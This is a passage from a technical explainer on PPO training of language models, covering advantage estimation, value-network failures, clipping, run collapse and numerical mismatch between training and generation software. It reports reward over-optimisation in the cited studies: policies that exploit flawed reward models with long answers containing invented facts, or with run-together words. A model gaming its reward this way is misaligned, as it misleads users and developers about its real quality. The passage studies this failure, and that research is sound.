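Adding up one-step errors gives estimates that rely more on actual rewards. With two of them, the prediction in the middle cancels:

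$$\delta_t+\delta_{t+1}=r_t+r_{t+1}+V_{t+2}-V_t.$$

Summing the temporal-difference errors to the end of the response gives $G_t-V_t$, the actual return minus the baseline. This estimate has no bias, however bad the network is, because $V_t$ depends only on text that comes before the token. But it includes the randomness of every later token. Stopping after one step avoids most of that randomness but uses $V_{t+1}$ in place of later rewards, so errors in $V_{t+1}$ bias the gradient.

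Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average the estimates of every length, giving the $k$-step one a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate longer than $l$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

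$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) uses only the one-step error at $\lambda=0$ and the actual return minus the baseline at $\lambda=1$. Values in between trade variance against bias. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful, because more samples reduce variance but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

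When the value network's predictions are accurate, lowering $\lambda$ can remove a lot of noise. In the earlier completion of 200 fifty-fifty choices, suppose the last token alone decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. A perfect value network predicts 0.5 until that token. At $\lambda=1$, each of the 199 irrelevant tokens still gets an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the last choice, and together they add a variance of about 12.4. This falls to about 0.58 at $\lambda=0.95$ and to zero at $\lambda=0$, reductions that no single baseline for the whole completion could achieve.

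### A completion of three tokens

Suppose a completion has three tokens, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The value network predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.5 before the third.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before it | One-step error | Advantage at λ = 1 | at λ = 0.95 | at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.1 |
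| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At $\lambda=0$, PPO makes the second token less probable, even though the completion earned the full reward, only because the prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.5. If that fall is accurate, the second token did lower the chance of success, and $\lambda=1$ gives it credit for a lucky third token. But if the true value rose from 0.6 to 0.7, PPO makes a good token less probable, and will do so each time the policy samples it until the value network improves. Sampling more completions from the same policy wouldn't correct the advantage's sign. In this example, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 makes the second token's advantage positive.

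### How the reward fades in long answers

Many implementations set $\lambda$ to 0.95, a default from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards keep arriving during an episode. In RLHF the main reward comes at the end. That reward has a weight of $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, in the advantage of a token 10 steps earlier. At 100 steps the weight is 0.6%, and at 200 it is 0.0035%.

This needn't hurt the policy if the value network is accurate, because a helpful token raises the next prediction. However, implementations often use the same $\lambda$ to build the network's own training targets, which are $V_t+\hat A_t$. At $\lambda=1$, the target is the actual return. At $\lambda=0.95$, for a token 100 steps from the end, the final reward has a weight of 0.6% and the network's own later predictions make up the other 99.4%, so information about the reward spreads back through a long answer very slowly.

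Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found this problem and a worse one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. As is usual in RLHF, they set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and started the value network as a copy of a reward model. The policy's answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and its scores fell.

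Nothing in the program that checked the answers favoured short ones, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the advantages and found that earlier tokens had higher ones. They traced this to the reward model's low outputs on unfinished text. A value network with the same outputs as Huang and colleagues' example summary, which rose from −4.87 to 0.65, would produce one-step errors adding up to 5.52 before any reward arrives, however good or bad the summary is. Early tokens therefore look like improvements in every completion, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias made the policy stop sooner.

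Their version of PPO, called VC-PPO, makes two changes:

- Before reinforcement learning starts, the value network trains on completions from a frozen policy, with actual returns as targets.
- During reinforcement learning, the value network's targets use $\lambda=1$, while the policy's advantages can use a lower value.

On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO 41.9%. GRPO, which has no value network, scored 35.8%. Pretraining the value network stopped the length collapse. About 100 steps worked best, and 50 and 150 gave lower scores.

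They then varied the policy's $\lambda$ and kept the value network's at 1. The policy scored 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The drop between 0.99 and 1 is decent evidence that gradient variance holds PPO back even with a better-trained value network. But the noisier gradient only made the policy learn less and didn't make it collapse, as the badly initialised value network had.

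VC-PPO scored 29.4% both without separate $\lambda$ settings and with $\lambda=1$ for the policy. These may be nearly the same configuration, in which case the comparison gives little evidence about the harm from fading targets.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at ByteDance, does test this. It adds five changes to VC-PPO's two and removes each in turn. The scores are again for AIME problems with automatically checked answers.

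| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without a λ that depends on length | 45 |
| VAPO without a wider upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without one of the other three changes | 53 to 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Apart from clipping, the three largest drops all came from removing changes to the value network or to the way PPO uses it. Removing clipping lowered the score about as much as removing the length rule. The run without pretraining had every other improvement but still collapsed as plain PPO did. Three runs of the full method peaked at 60 to 61, and none crashed.

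VAPO's rule for length sets the policy's $\lambda$ to

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

for a completion of $l$ tokens. This gives 0.9 for 200 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the weights always add up to about 5% of the completion's length. The final reward still reaches the first token of a long answer with a weight of only about two billionths. The rule makes long answers less dependent on any single prediction, but it can't rescue a value network that predicts badly throughout.

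### A good fit can hide poor rankings

A value network can also fail after a good start and plenty of training. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked one's predictions by stopping maths solutions after each reasoning step and having the policy write 256 fresh continuations from each point. They used the share that reached the right answer as their estimate of the true value, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

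Their main analysis used a DeepSeekMath policy with 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share of the value network's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only 65%. The network often gave high values to steps from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to steps from which it nearly always did. Its errors were also larger later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network memorises the openings of solutions, which resemble one another, and generalises poorly to the more varied text that follows.

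They also tested how often the network gave its highest prediction to the best of five possible next steps from the same point. An advantage depends on this kind of comparison. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the network did hardly better for most of training.

Explained variance, the usual diagnostic, would not have revealed the problem. It is the fraction of the variation in returns that the network's predictions account for, and here it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which engineers would normally consider healthy. A network can probably reach such figures by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Distinguishing good next steps from bad ones within the same problem is harder, and adds little to explained variance because most steps barely change the chance of success.

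Two papers from autumn 2026 describe the same weakness in the value network. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) uses the term value flattening for the way its predictions hardly change between neighbouring steps of a solution, even when fresh continuations show a sharp rise or fall in value. The effect also appeared in a small game where an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, and the predictions became smoother as the map grew. *TPPO* (2026) also finds that standard value networks fail to track changes in value from token to token.

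If the predictions are flat, the one-step errors are close to zero except for the last. At $\lambda=1$, every token gets about the same advantage, so the value network does no more than a single baseline for the prompt would. At $\lambda=0.95$, the last few dozen tokens get nearly all the credit, whether or not they mattered.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces the value network with the average result of nine new continuations from each reasoning step. It changes nothing else, and uses settings the team had tuned for ordinary PPO. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, each update took up to twice as long, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about two-thirds of the time. With a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, it needed nine times fewer updates and a third of PPO's time.

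The two methods differ only in how they estimate values, so this is strong evidence that the value network's errors slow learning. It is weaker evidence that they cause instability, because the ordinary PPO runs were well tuned and also improved. VinePPO did well even with few continuations, whose average is an unbiased but noisy estimate. Noise still had some effect, since accuracy rose as the number of continuations went from one to three to nine.

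### EasyPPO: cut-off answers and noisy prompts

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, looked for failures that develop during training. They used Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters and three tasks:

- FrontierCS, open-ended programming problems on which a program gives each solution a score on a continuous scale
- maths problems with right or wrong answers, tested on the 2024 AIME
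- Search-R1, questions that the model answers after several rounds of searching

All the runs used $\lambda=1$, so fading rewards can't explain what went wrong. Each policy update used a new batch of completions, so PPO's clipping had nothing to limit. The value network always trained for 30 steps before the policy changed.

The first problem was answers that hit the length limit. Their rewards are unreliable because they are unfinished, and developers often drop them. On FrontierCS, PPO's reward collapsed repeatedly when the team kept them. When the team dropped them from both networks' training, the finished answers kept improving, but the share of cut-off answers approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.

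Suppose the policy finishes half its answers, and the average reward is 0.8 for finished answers and 0 for cut-off ones. The average across all answers is then 0.4. A value network trained only on finished answers predicts 0.8, so a typical finished answer has an advantage of zero, and training on it doesn't make the policy more likely to finish. A value network trained on all answers predicts 0.4, which gives the same finished answer an advantage of 0.4.

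Zhou and colleagues prove this for the simplified case in which a whole answer counts as one action and the network predicts perfectly. If $C$ means that the answer finishes, dropping cut-off answers from both networks gives an average update of $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]$, the gradient of the reward among finished answers. Dropping them only from the policy's updates gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]+\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]-\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(C).$$

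The extra term pushes the policy to finish whenever finished answers earn more than the average. EasyPPO's first change therefore drops cut-off answers from the policy's updates but keeps them in the value network's updates. This gave the most stable of the three FrontierCS runs and the highest overall reward, although cut-off answers still surged and the reward fell near step 160.

Their second change deals with prompts whose rewards vary a lot. When the network makes a prediction $V$ for a prompt with average return $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared size of the gradient at its output layer is proportional to

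$$(V-\mu)^2+\sigma^2.$$

Training shrinks the first term but can't shrink the second, which comes from the policy's randomness. Suppose the network predicts two prompts perfectly, and their returns have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.05. The noisier prompt still produces squared gradients 36 times as large, though the network has nothing left to learn from either. Because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, these random updates also disturb its predictions for other prompts.

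The team measured this on 512 FrontierCS answers at each of three points in training. Prompts with more variable returns did produce larger gradients, and the pattern grew stronger as training went on. EasyPPO divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns, which it estimates from the 16 or 32 answers it samples per prompt. A minimum value for the divisor stops prompts with nearly identical returns from getting enormous weights. The best prediction for each prompt is still its average return, but noisy prompts no longer dominate the gradient.

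The third change limits the damage from the outliers that remain. Engineers commonly cap the gradient norm, scaling down any gradient that exceeds the cap. This is separate from PPO's clipping of the policy update. If one answer in a batch of 512 produces a huge gradient, the cap shrinks the contribution of the other 511 as well. EasyPPO splits each batch into four and updates the value network after each part, so that an outlier affects only its own quarter. However, smaller parts average out less noise, and without the weighting by standard deviation, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse.

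The table shows each method's best validation score. HL-Gauss PPO is a rival method whose value network predicts a probability for each of 101 ranges of return instead of a single number.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with only the first change | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its language-modelling loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
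| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's best scores are 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points higher than PPO's on the three tasks, or 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47% in relative terms. Each method was run only once per task, so the smaller differences may well be luck. The AIME gain is less than half of one problem on a 30-problem test. But best scores understate the difference in stability, because a run that collapses after its peak keeps its best score. EasyPPO was the only method that didn't collapse on any of the three tasks.

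The team repeated one comparison on FrontierCS with three runs per method. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs with only the first change did. This fits the team's explanation but is weak evidence for it. If two of the six runs were going to collapse regardless of method, there would be a one in five chance that both were runs with only the first change.

VAPO's poor results show that a fix that works in one setting may not work in another. It had trained without crashing in its developers' own maths runs, but here it did worse than plain PPO on two of the three tasks. Explained variance was also misleading again. For HL-Gauss PPO on FrontierCS, it approached its maximum of 1 only after the policy had collapsed, presumably because a collapsed policy's rewards are easy to predict.

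### What carries over to preference rewards

The VC-PPO, VAPO, VinePPO and EasyPPO experiments all used automatically checked answers. Some of their findings should still apply to RLHF, because they don't depend on where the reward comes from.

The bias from copying a reward model is if anything more relevant in RLHF, where developers always have a reward model to copy. Both OpenAI's InstructGPT team and Zheng and colleagues started their value networks from copies of reward models. Answer length matters more for the fading of the reward. The fading is severe over thousands of tokens of reasoning, milder in a chat reply, and barely matters in a 50-token summary, where the reward's weight at the first token is still about 8%.

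The argument about cut-off answers applies to any reward. The temptation to drop these answers is at least as strong with a preference-trained reward model, because it has no valid score for them. Huang and colleagues' fixed reward of −1 avoids the problem, provided that finished answers get more than that. Prompts with noisy returns are also likely in RLHF. The value network must also learn the reward model's offset, an arbitrary zero point that differs from prompt to prompt.

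It is much less certain how badly value networks rank next steps in ordinary dialogue. A single wrong step can ruin a maths solution, while the quality of a chat reply may change more gradually. Researchers could repeat the VinePPO test with a preference reward model scoring the fresh continuations, but none of these experiments did.

A value network can't correct a reward model's systematic mistakes. It learns to predict the reward as given, so if the reward model scores long answers too highly, an accurate value network will predict higher rewards for policies that write them. *VRPO* (2025) argues that errors in the reward pass through GAE into the advantages, and that a stronger value network can compensate by giving less weight to irrelevant text. This may help with random errors, but it is hard to see how it could remove a consistent bias.

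Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *DVPO*. Their value network predicts a distribution of returns at each token, represented by 200 quantiles. Training narrows the low end of the distribution to reduce the effect of wrongly low rewards, and widens the high end to avoid ruling out promising answers. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on customer-style dialogues, using a learned reward model that made frequent mistakes, then tested the policy in conversations with GPT-4o.

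The model scored 86.26% on average before any reinforcement learning. PPO lowered this slightly to 85.20%, while DVPO raised it to 86.79%, a gain too small to show much. GRPO, which has no value network, lowered it to 28.75%, so removing the value network did not protect against a bad reward model in this case.

The gains were larger on science and maths questions, where the training labels came from a majority vote among five of the model's own answers and were often wrong. After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.63% across seven tests and PPO averaged 37.34%. That result depended heavily on a setting that controls how much of each end of the distribution DVPO adjusts. DVPO clearly beat PPO at 0.1, matched it at 0.2, and did worse at 0 and 0.05.

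## The clipped update, and how PPO runs collapse

PPO reuses each batch of completions for several gradient steps because generating text is slow. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the batch, and the advantages computed from that batch become less accurate as the policy keeps changing. PPO's clipped objective is meant to keep this reuse safe.

### The training loop

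One round of PPO goes as follows. The numbers are the settings Huang and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts.

1. The policy writes 512 completions of up to 53 tokens, and the software records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each completion.
3. The software deducts the per-token KL penalty, with $\beta=0.05$, and adds the reward model's score at the last token.
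4. The value network predicts the return at every token, and the software combines predictions and rewards into advantages.
5. The optimiser takes several gradient steps on the policy and the value network. Huang and colleagues went through the batch four times, with one step each time. Other developers split the batch into smaller groups (minibatches) and take a step on each.
6. The software discards the batch, and the updated policy starts again at step 1.

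A full run used a million completions over about 1,950 rounds and 7,800 gradient steps. Besides the policy and the value network, the software has to run the reference model and the reward model, which Huang and colleagues moved out of GPU memory for their largest policy. It doesn't need to keep a copy of the policy that generated the batch, because that policy's probabilities are already recorded.

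### The clipped objective

The importance ratio of a token is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

At the first gradient step of a round, every ratio is 1. The gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so raising the average of $\rho_t\hat A_t$ begins as an ordinary policy-gradient step. Later steps weight each token by its ratio, to allow for the policy having changed. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, maximising this average without any constraint would make the updates far too large. PPO therefore maximises

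$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. Developers often set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it generated the batch. The table shows what happens as that probability changes during the round, for advantages of 2 and −2.

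| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | active |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | active |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | zero |
| −2 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | zero |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | −2.2 | −2.2 | active |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | active |

PPO uses the smaller of the two terms. When that is the clipped term, the gradient is zero because the term is constant. A token with a positive advantage therefore stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.12, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability drops below 0.08. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient is not zeroed and can still correct it.

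### What clipping does not bound

The original PPO paper says that clipping "removes the incentive" for a ratio to leave the interval, but this does not guarantee that the ratio stays inside. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as an approximation to a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy.

Clipping has no effect on the first step of a round, because every ratio is still 1. Only the learning rate and any cap on the gradient norm limit that step. Later, a token's ratio can leave the clipping interval because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. If it leaves in the direction its advantage favours, its own gradient becomes zero, so the objective does nothing to bring it back. If it leaves in the other direction, its gradient is not clipped, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10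 gets ten times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

The interval also applies to each token separately. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.1, clipping affects none of them, but the whole completion becomes 190 million times more probable. The interval also resets every round. A token whose probability rises by 20% per round goes from 0.1% to 85% in 37 rounds, and Huang and colleagues' runs had 1,950. The KL penalty restrains this slower drift because it is always measured against the same frozen model.

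### A collapse behind smooth curves

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with ordinary PPO, using a reward model fitted to human-labelled pairs. The reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but the answers did not improve in human or GPT-4 evaluations.

They call this pattern collapse. The policy settled into particular kinds of answer that the reward model scored far too highly. Before the collapse, the distribution of rewards on a validation set stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next, but afterwards it grew a long tail. The reward model's mistakes suggest how this happened. In the Chinese test pairs where it disagreed most with the labellers, it preferred noticeably longer answers, many of which contained invented facts, and the collapsed policy's answers were also longer.

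Zheng and colleagues recommend watching three other quantities:

- the KL divergence from the reference model
- the average length of the answers
- the perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token (a perplexity of 5 is like choosing among five equally likely tokens)

In the collapsed run, perplexity fell as the answers grew longer and more alike. These measures can reveal a problem while the reward is still rising, because the reward also rises when the reward model overrates the policy's answers. Zheng and colleagues call them more informative than the reward but did not measure how much warning they give. Length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in all their runs, including the stable ones, so an early change doesn't prove there is a problem.

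This failure was over-optimisation, since noisy gradients would not have produced smooth losses and a steadily rising reward. Zheng and colleagues, like many others, discuss it as instability.

### What mattered in PPO-max

The team then varied one part of PPO at a time and combined the changes that helped into a recipe called PPO-max.

| Change | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Per-token KL penalty, weight 0.05 | Allowed much longer stable training |
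| Normalising and clipping rewards | Steadier, but signs of the same collapse with longer training |
| Only dividing rewards by their running spread | No clear difference |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| Bonus for varied token choices (entropy bonus) | Stable when tuned, but failed after a 10% change in one threshold |
| Training the value network before the policy | Steadier start |
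| Different values of $\epsilon$ | Little effect |
| Different caps on the gradient norm | No clear difference |

PPO-max normalises and clips the rewards, adds the KL penalty and pretrains the value network. It also keeps only a small store of past completions, caps the gradient norm and mixes in some ordinary language-model training. Training ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts that tested for harmful answers, people preferred the PPO-max model's answers in 62% of cases and the supervised model's in 5%. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%.

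The KL penalty mattered much more than the width of the clipping interval. This fits the smooth curves, since the damage built up over many rounds as the policy drifted towards the reward model's mistakes, without needing any very large update. In another test that supports this, Zheng and colleagues tied the old policy to the frozen reference model, which they compare to an unlimited store of past completions. They expected such stale data to do serious harm, but training only fluctuated in its later stages.

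It is less clear how far this generalises. Anthropic's researchers had earlier used a penalty weight of 0.001 and found that it had no significant effect on training. Most of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons used part of their Chinese data and stopped before the policy reached its best result, and all used one size of model. They also warn that a stable run does not necessarily produce a better model.

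### Four seeds and two failures

Huang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes with four seeds each and reported the failed runs too. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The failed policies ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

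These two runs had a higher total reward than the runs that wrote sensible summaries, even after the penalty at $\beta=0.05$ subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points. PPO had successfully increased the reward, but the reward was badly wrong for this kind of text.

The small reward models were inaccurate from the start. They agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. It is harder to say why two seeds failed and two didn't. Each seed had its own supervised model and reward model, so the difference may have come from the reward models and not from luck in PPO's sampling. A developer who saw two of four runs fail with identical settings could easily blame noisy gradients.

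Huang and colleagues also explain why developers must turn off dropout, which disables a random part of the network on each training pass. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability on each pass, even when the parameters haven't changed. This makes the KL penalty unreliable, and the importance ratios are no longer 1 at the start of a round. A log-probability that comes out 0.18 too high gives a ratio of 1.2, so PPO would skip the update for a good token before the policy had learned anything from it.

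### Is the shape of the loss to blame?

Supervised fine-tuning updates the same parameters in the same kind of model as PPO, but it rarely collapses. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) tries to explain this difference by examining the logits, the scores that a network gives to every token in its vocabulary before converting them to probabilities.

In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the target token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's probability. Training raises $p$, so the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. For a token that PPO has not clipped, the size is

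$$\frac{|\hat A|}{p_{\text{old}}}\;p\,(1-p).$$

With $p_{\text{old}}$ fixed, this is largest at $p=0.5$. Suppose a token has an advantage of −1 and starts at a probability of 0.9. As its probability falls, the loss improves but the gradient grows from 0.10 to 0.22, until the probability reaches 0.72 and clipping takes over. In PPO training, the researchers also saw gradients grow for tokens with negative advantages until clipping removed them, and shrink for tokens with positive advantages, so negative-advantage tokens dominated the updates.

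The formula also limits the problem of growing gradients to tokens the policy was fairly sure of. If a token with a negative advantage starts at a probability of 0.5 or less, its gradient shrinks as training pushes the probability down. At the first step of a round, when $p=p_{\text{old}}$, the gradient's size is $|\hat A|(1-p)$, which is largest for rare tokens, not for those near 0.5. A fine-tuned model is sure of many of its tokens, though, so the growing gradients could still add up.

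The paper's theory concerns convexity. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no humps or separate valleys. The supervised loss is convex in the logits, and the PPO loss is not. If $\theta^*$ is a nearby set of almost optimal parameters, $z$ the current logits and $z^*$ the logits at $\theta^*$, the main proposition states that a loss convex in the logits satisfies

$$\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L},\,\theta-\theta^*\rangle\;\approx\;\langle\nabla_z\mathcal{L},\,z-z^*\rangle\;\ge\;0.$$

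The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The inequality means that, at least approximately, a step against the gradient never points away from $\theta^*$.

The proposition assumes that the logits change almost in proportion to the parameters over the whole distance to $\theta^*$. As a check, the researchers measured how far PPO moved the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After 4,000 steps, the change was less than 0.05% of the parameters' overall size. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee proportionality. The check also ends rather early, because the gradient norm in their example of an unstable run only began to oscillate after about 6,000 steps.

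A larger gap in the argument is that the proposition shows that a convex loss gives well-aimed steps, but not that a non-convex loss makes runs collapse. The average reward itself isn't bowl-shaped in the logits. In the earlier example with two completions, it was $c+\sigma(z)$, an S-shaped curve. Non-convexity therefore isn't specific to clipping, since it affects any method that directly maximises the average reward, including plain REINFORCE.

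The proposed remedy, LCO, makes each update resemble supervised learning. It adds $\hat A/\beta$ to the old logits to get a target, then fits the policy to that target with a convex loss, so the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches the target. In the example run, PPO's gradient norm oscillated, and its accuracy and the probabilities of its sampled tokens fell, while LCO remained steady. The table gives averages over four seeds for the version of LCO that matches probabilities.

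| Policy and test | PPO | LCO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, competition maths (MATH500) | 67.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, competition maths (MATH500) | 55.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, general instructions (AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length) | 27.2 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general instructions (same test) | 25.8 | 25.6 |

Most of these experiments took their advantages from a DPO-trained model, which can supply one for every token in the vocabulary, rather than from an ordinary reward model. When LCO received an advantage only for the token the policy had sampled, it still beat PPO by 63.3% to 55.2% on MATH500 with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, so the richer feedback can't explain the whole gain. However, PPO ran with published or default settings, and LCO changes the target, the loss and the size of the updates together. No experiment changed the convexity alone. The researchers list noisy advantages,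 stale data and the variance of importance ratios as other causes of instability.

### When two programs disagree about a probability

Importance ratios are also wrong when the software computes a token's probability inconsistently. Dropout can cause this, but it is easy to turn off. Rounding errors are harder to remove. Large training systems usually generate text with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Because the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters and text.

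*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this mismatch from ordinary learning by splitting the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}}.$$

The left-hand factor of the product measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the batch, and PPO clips it. The other factor measures the disagreement between the programs, which exists before the policy moves, and clipping does not change it. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the gap caused by updates grows as the policy moves, while the numerical gap between the programs stays roughly constant through training.

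The numerical gap arises because computers round the result of every operation, so the order of operations matters. Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 does the same. But if the two small numbers are added together first, adding their sum of 0.006 to 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. Two programs that split up the same sum differently can therefore disagree by almost 1%.

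*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the mismatch to BF16. FP16, an older format, also has 16 bits but uses three more of them for precision, which makes its steps eight times finer. With FP16, both orders of addition above give the same answer. But FP16 has a narrower range, so it can't represent numbers above about 66,000, and very small gradients round to zero unless the software scales them up first. BF16 became the standard because it avoids those problems during pretraining.

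To measure the mismatch, Qi and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer competition maths problems, then recomputed the probabilities in the training program. The two sets of probabilities agreed much more closely in FP16. The model scored about the same in either format, so the extra precision alone did not improve its maths. But Qi and colleagues report that training in FP16 was more stable and reached higher rewards across several algorithms and model families, and in two training frameworks. The rounding is the same whatever supplies the reward, though these experiments used reasoning tasks rather than human preferences.

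### Why more samples do not help

The mismatch biases the policy gradient, which is an average over the trainer's probabilities, because the completions are sampled from the generator's. Drawing more completions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

The reward's offset can also make this bias larger. In the two-completion example, the reward model scored A at 11 and B at 10, and the true gradient was 0.25. Suppose the trainer assigns A a probability of 0.50, but the generator produces it 51% of the time. The average estimate becomes $0.51\times5.5-0.49\times5.0$, or about 0.36, which is 42% too large. Subtracting the mean reward first brings it back to 0.25. A baseline therefore reduces this bias as well as noise.

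Small gaps compound over a long answer because a completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the gap for each token as the trainer's log-probability minus the generator's. If each gap is 0.01 in size, so the trainer and generator disagree by about 1% on every token, the ratio for a whole completion typically reaches the following values.

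| Tokens | Gaps in random directions | Gaps all in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 1.15 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | $3\times10^{43}$ |

Real errors are probably much closer to the random case, but a disagreement that hardly matters in a short chat reply can still be serious over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

The average gap may also be the wrong thing to watch. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, says that a few tokens or even a single one often set off a collapse. The generator might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while the other tokens in the same sequence differed by about 0.001. That one token shifts the sequence's log-probability by about 3.7, as much as 370 tokens each off by 1% in the same direction. Batches with more of these tokens also had larger gradient norms. *LongCat-Next*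 reports that filtering the data by the size of the difference kept the bad data out of training. The link with gradient norms is only a correlation, and a policy that is already breaking down may well produce more tokens on which the generator and trainer disagree.

Developers can correct the bias by weighting each completion by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. This is right on average, but the weights can be extreme, as the table above shows, which brings back high variance. Capping the weights or applying them token by token reduces the variance but leaves some of the bias. Qi and colleagues say common implementations also need an extra pass through the network, which adds about 25% to the computation needed for training. They prefer to remove the mismatch itself, and using FP16 is one of several ways to do that. Others have written arithmetic routines whose results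 do not depend on how many requests the computer handles together, or have used 32-bit numbers for the network's last layer, although Qi and colleagues cite evidence that using 32-bit numbers there does not prevent collapse.

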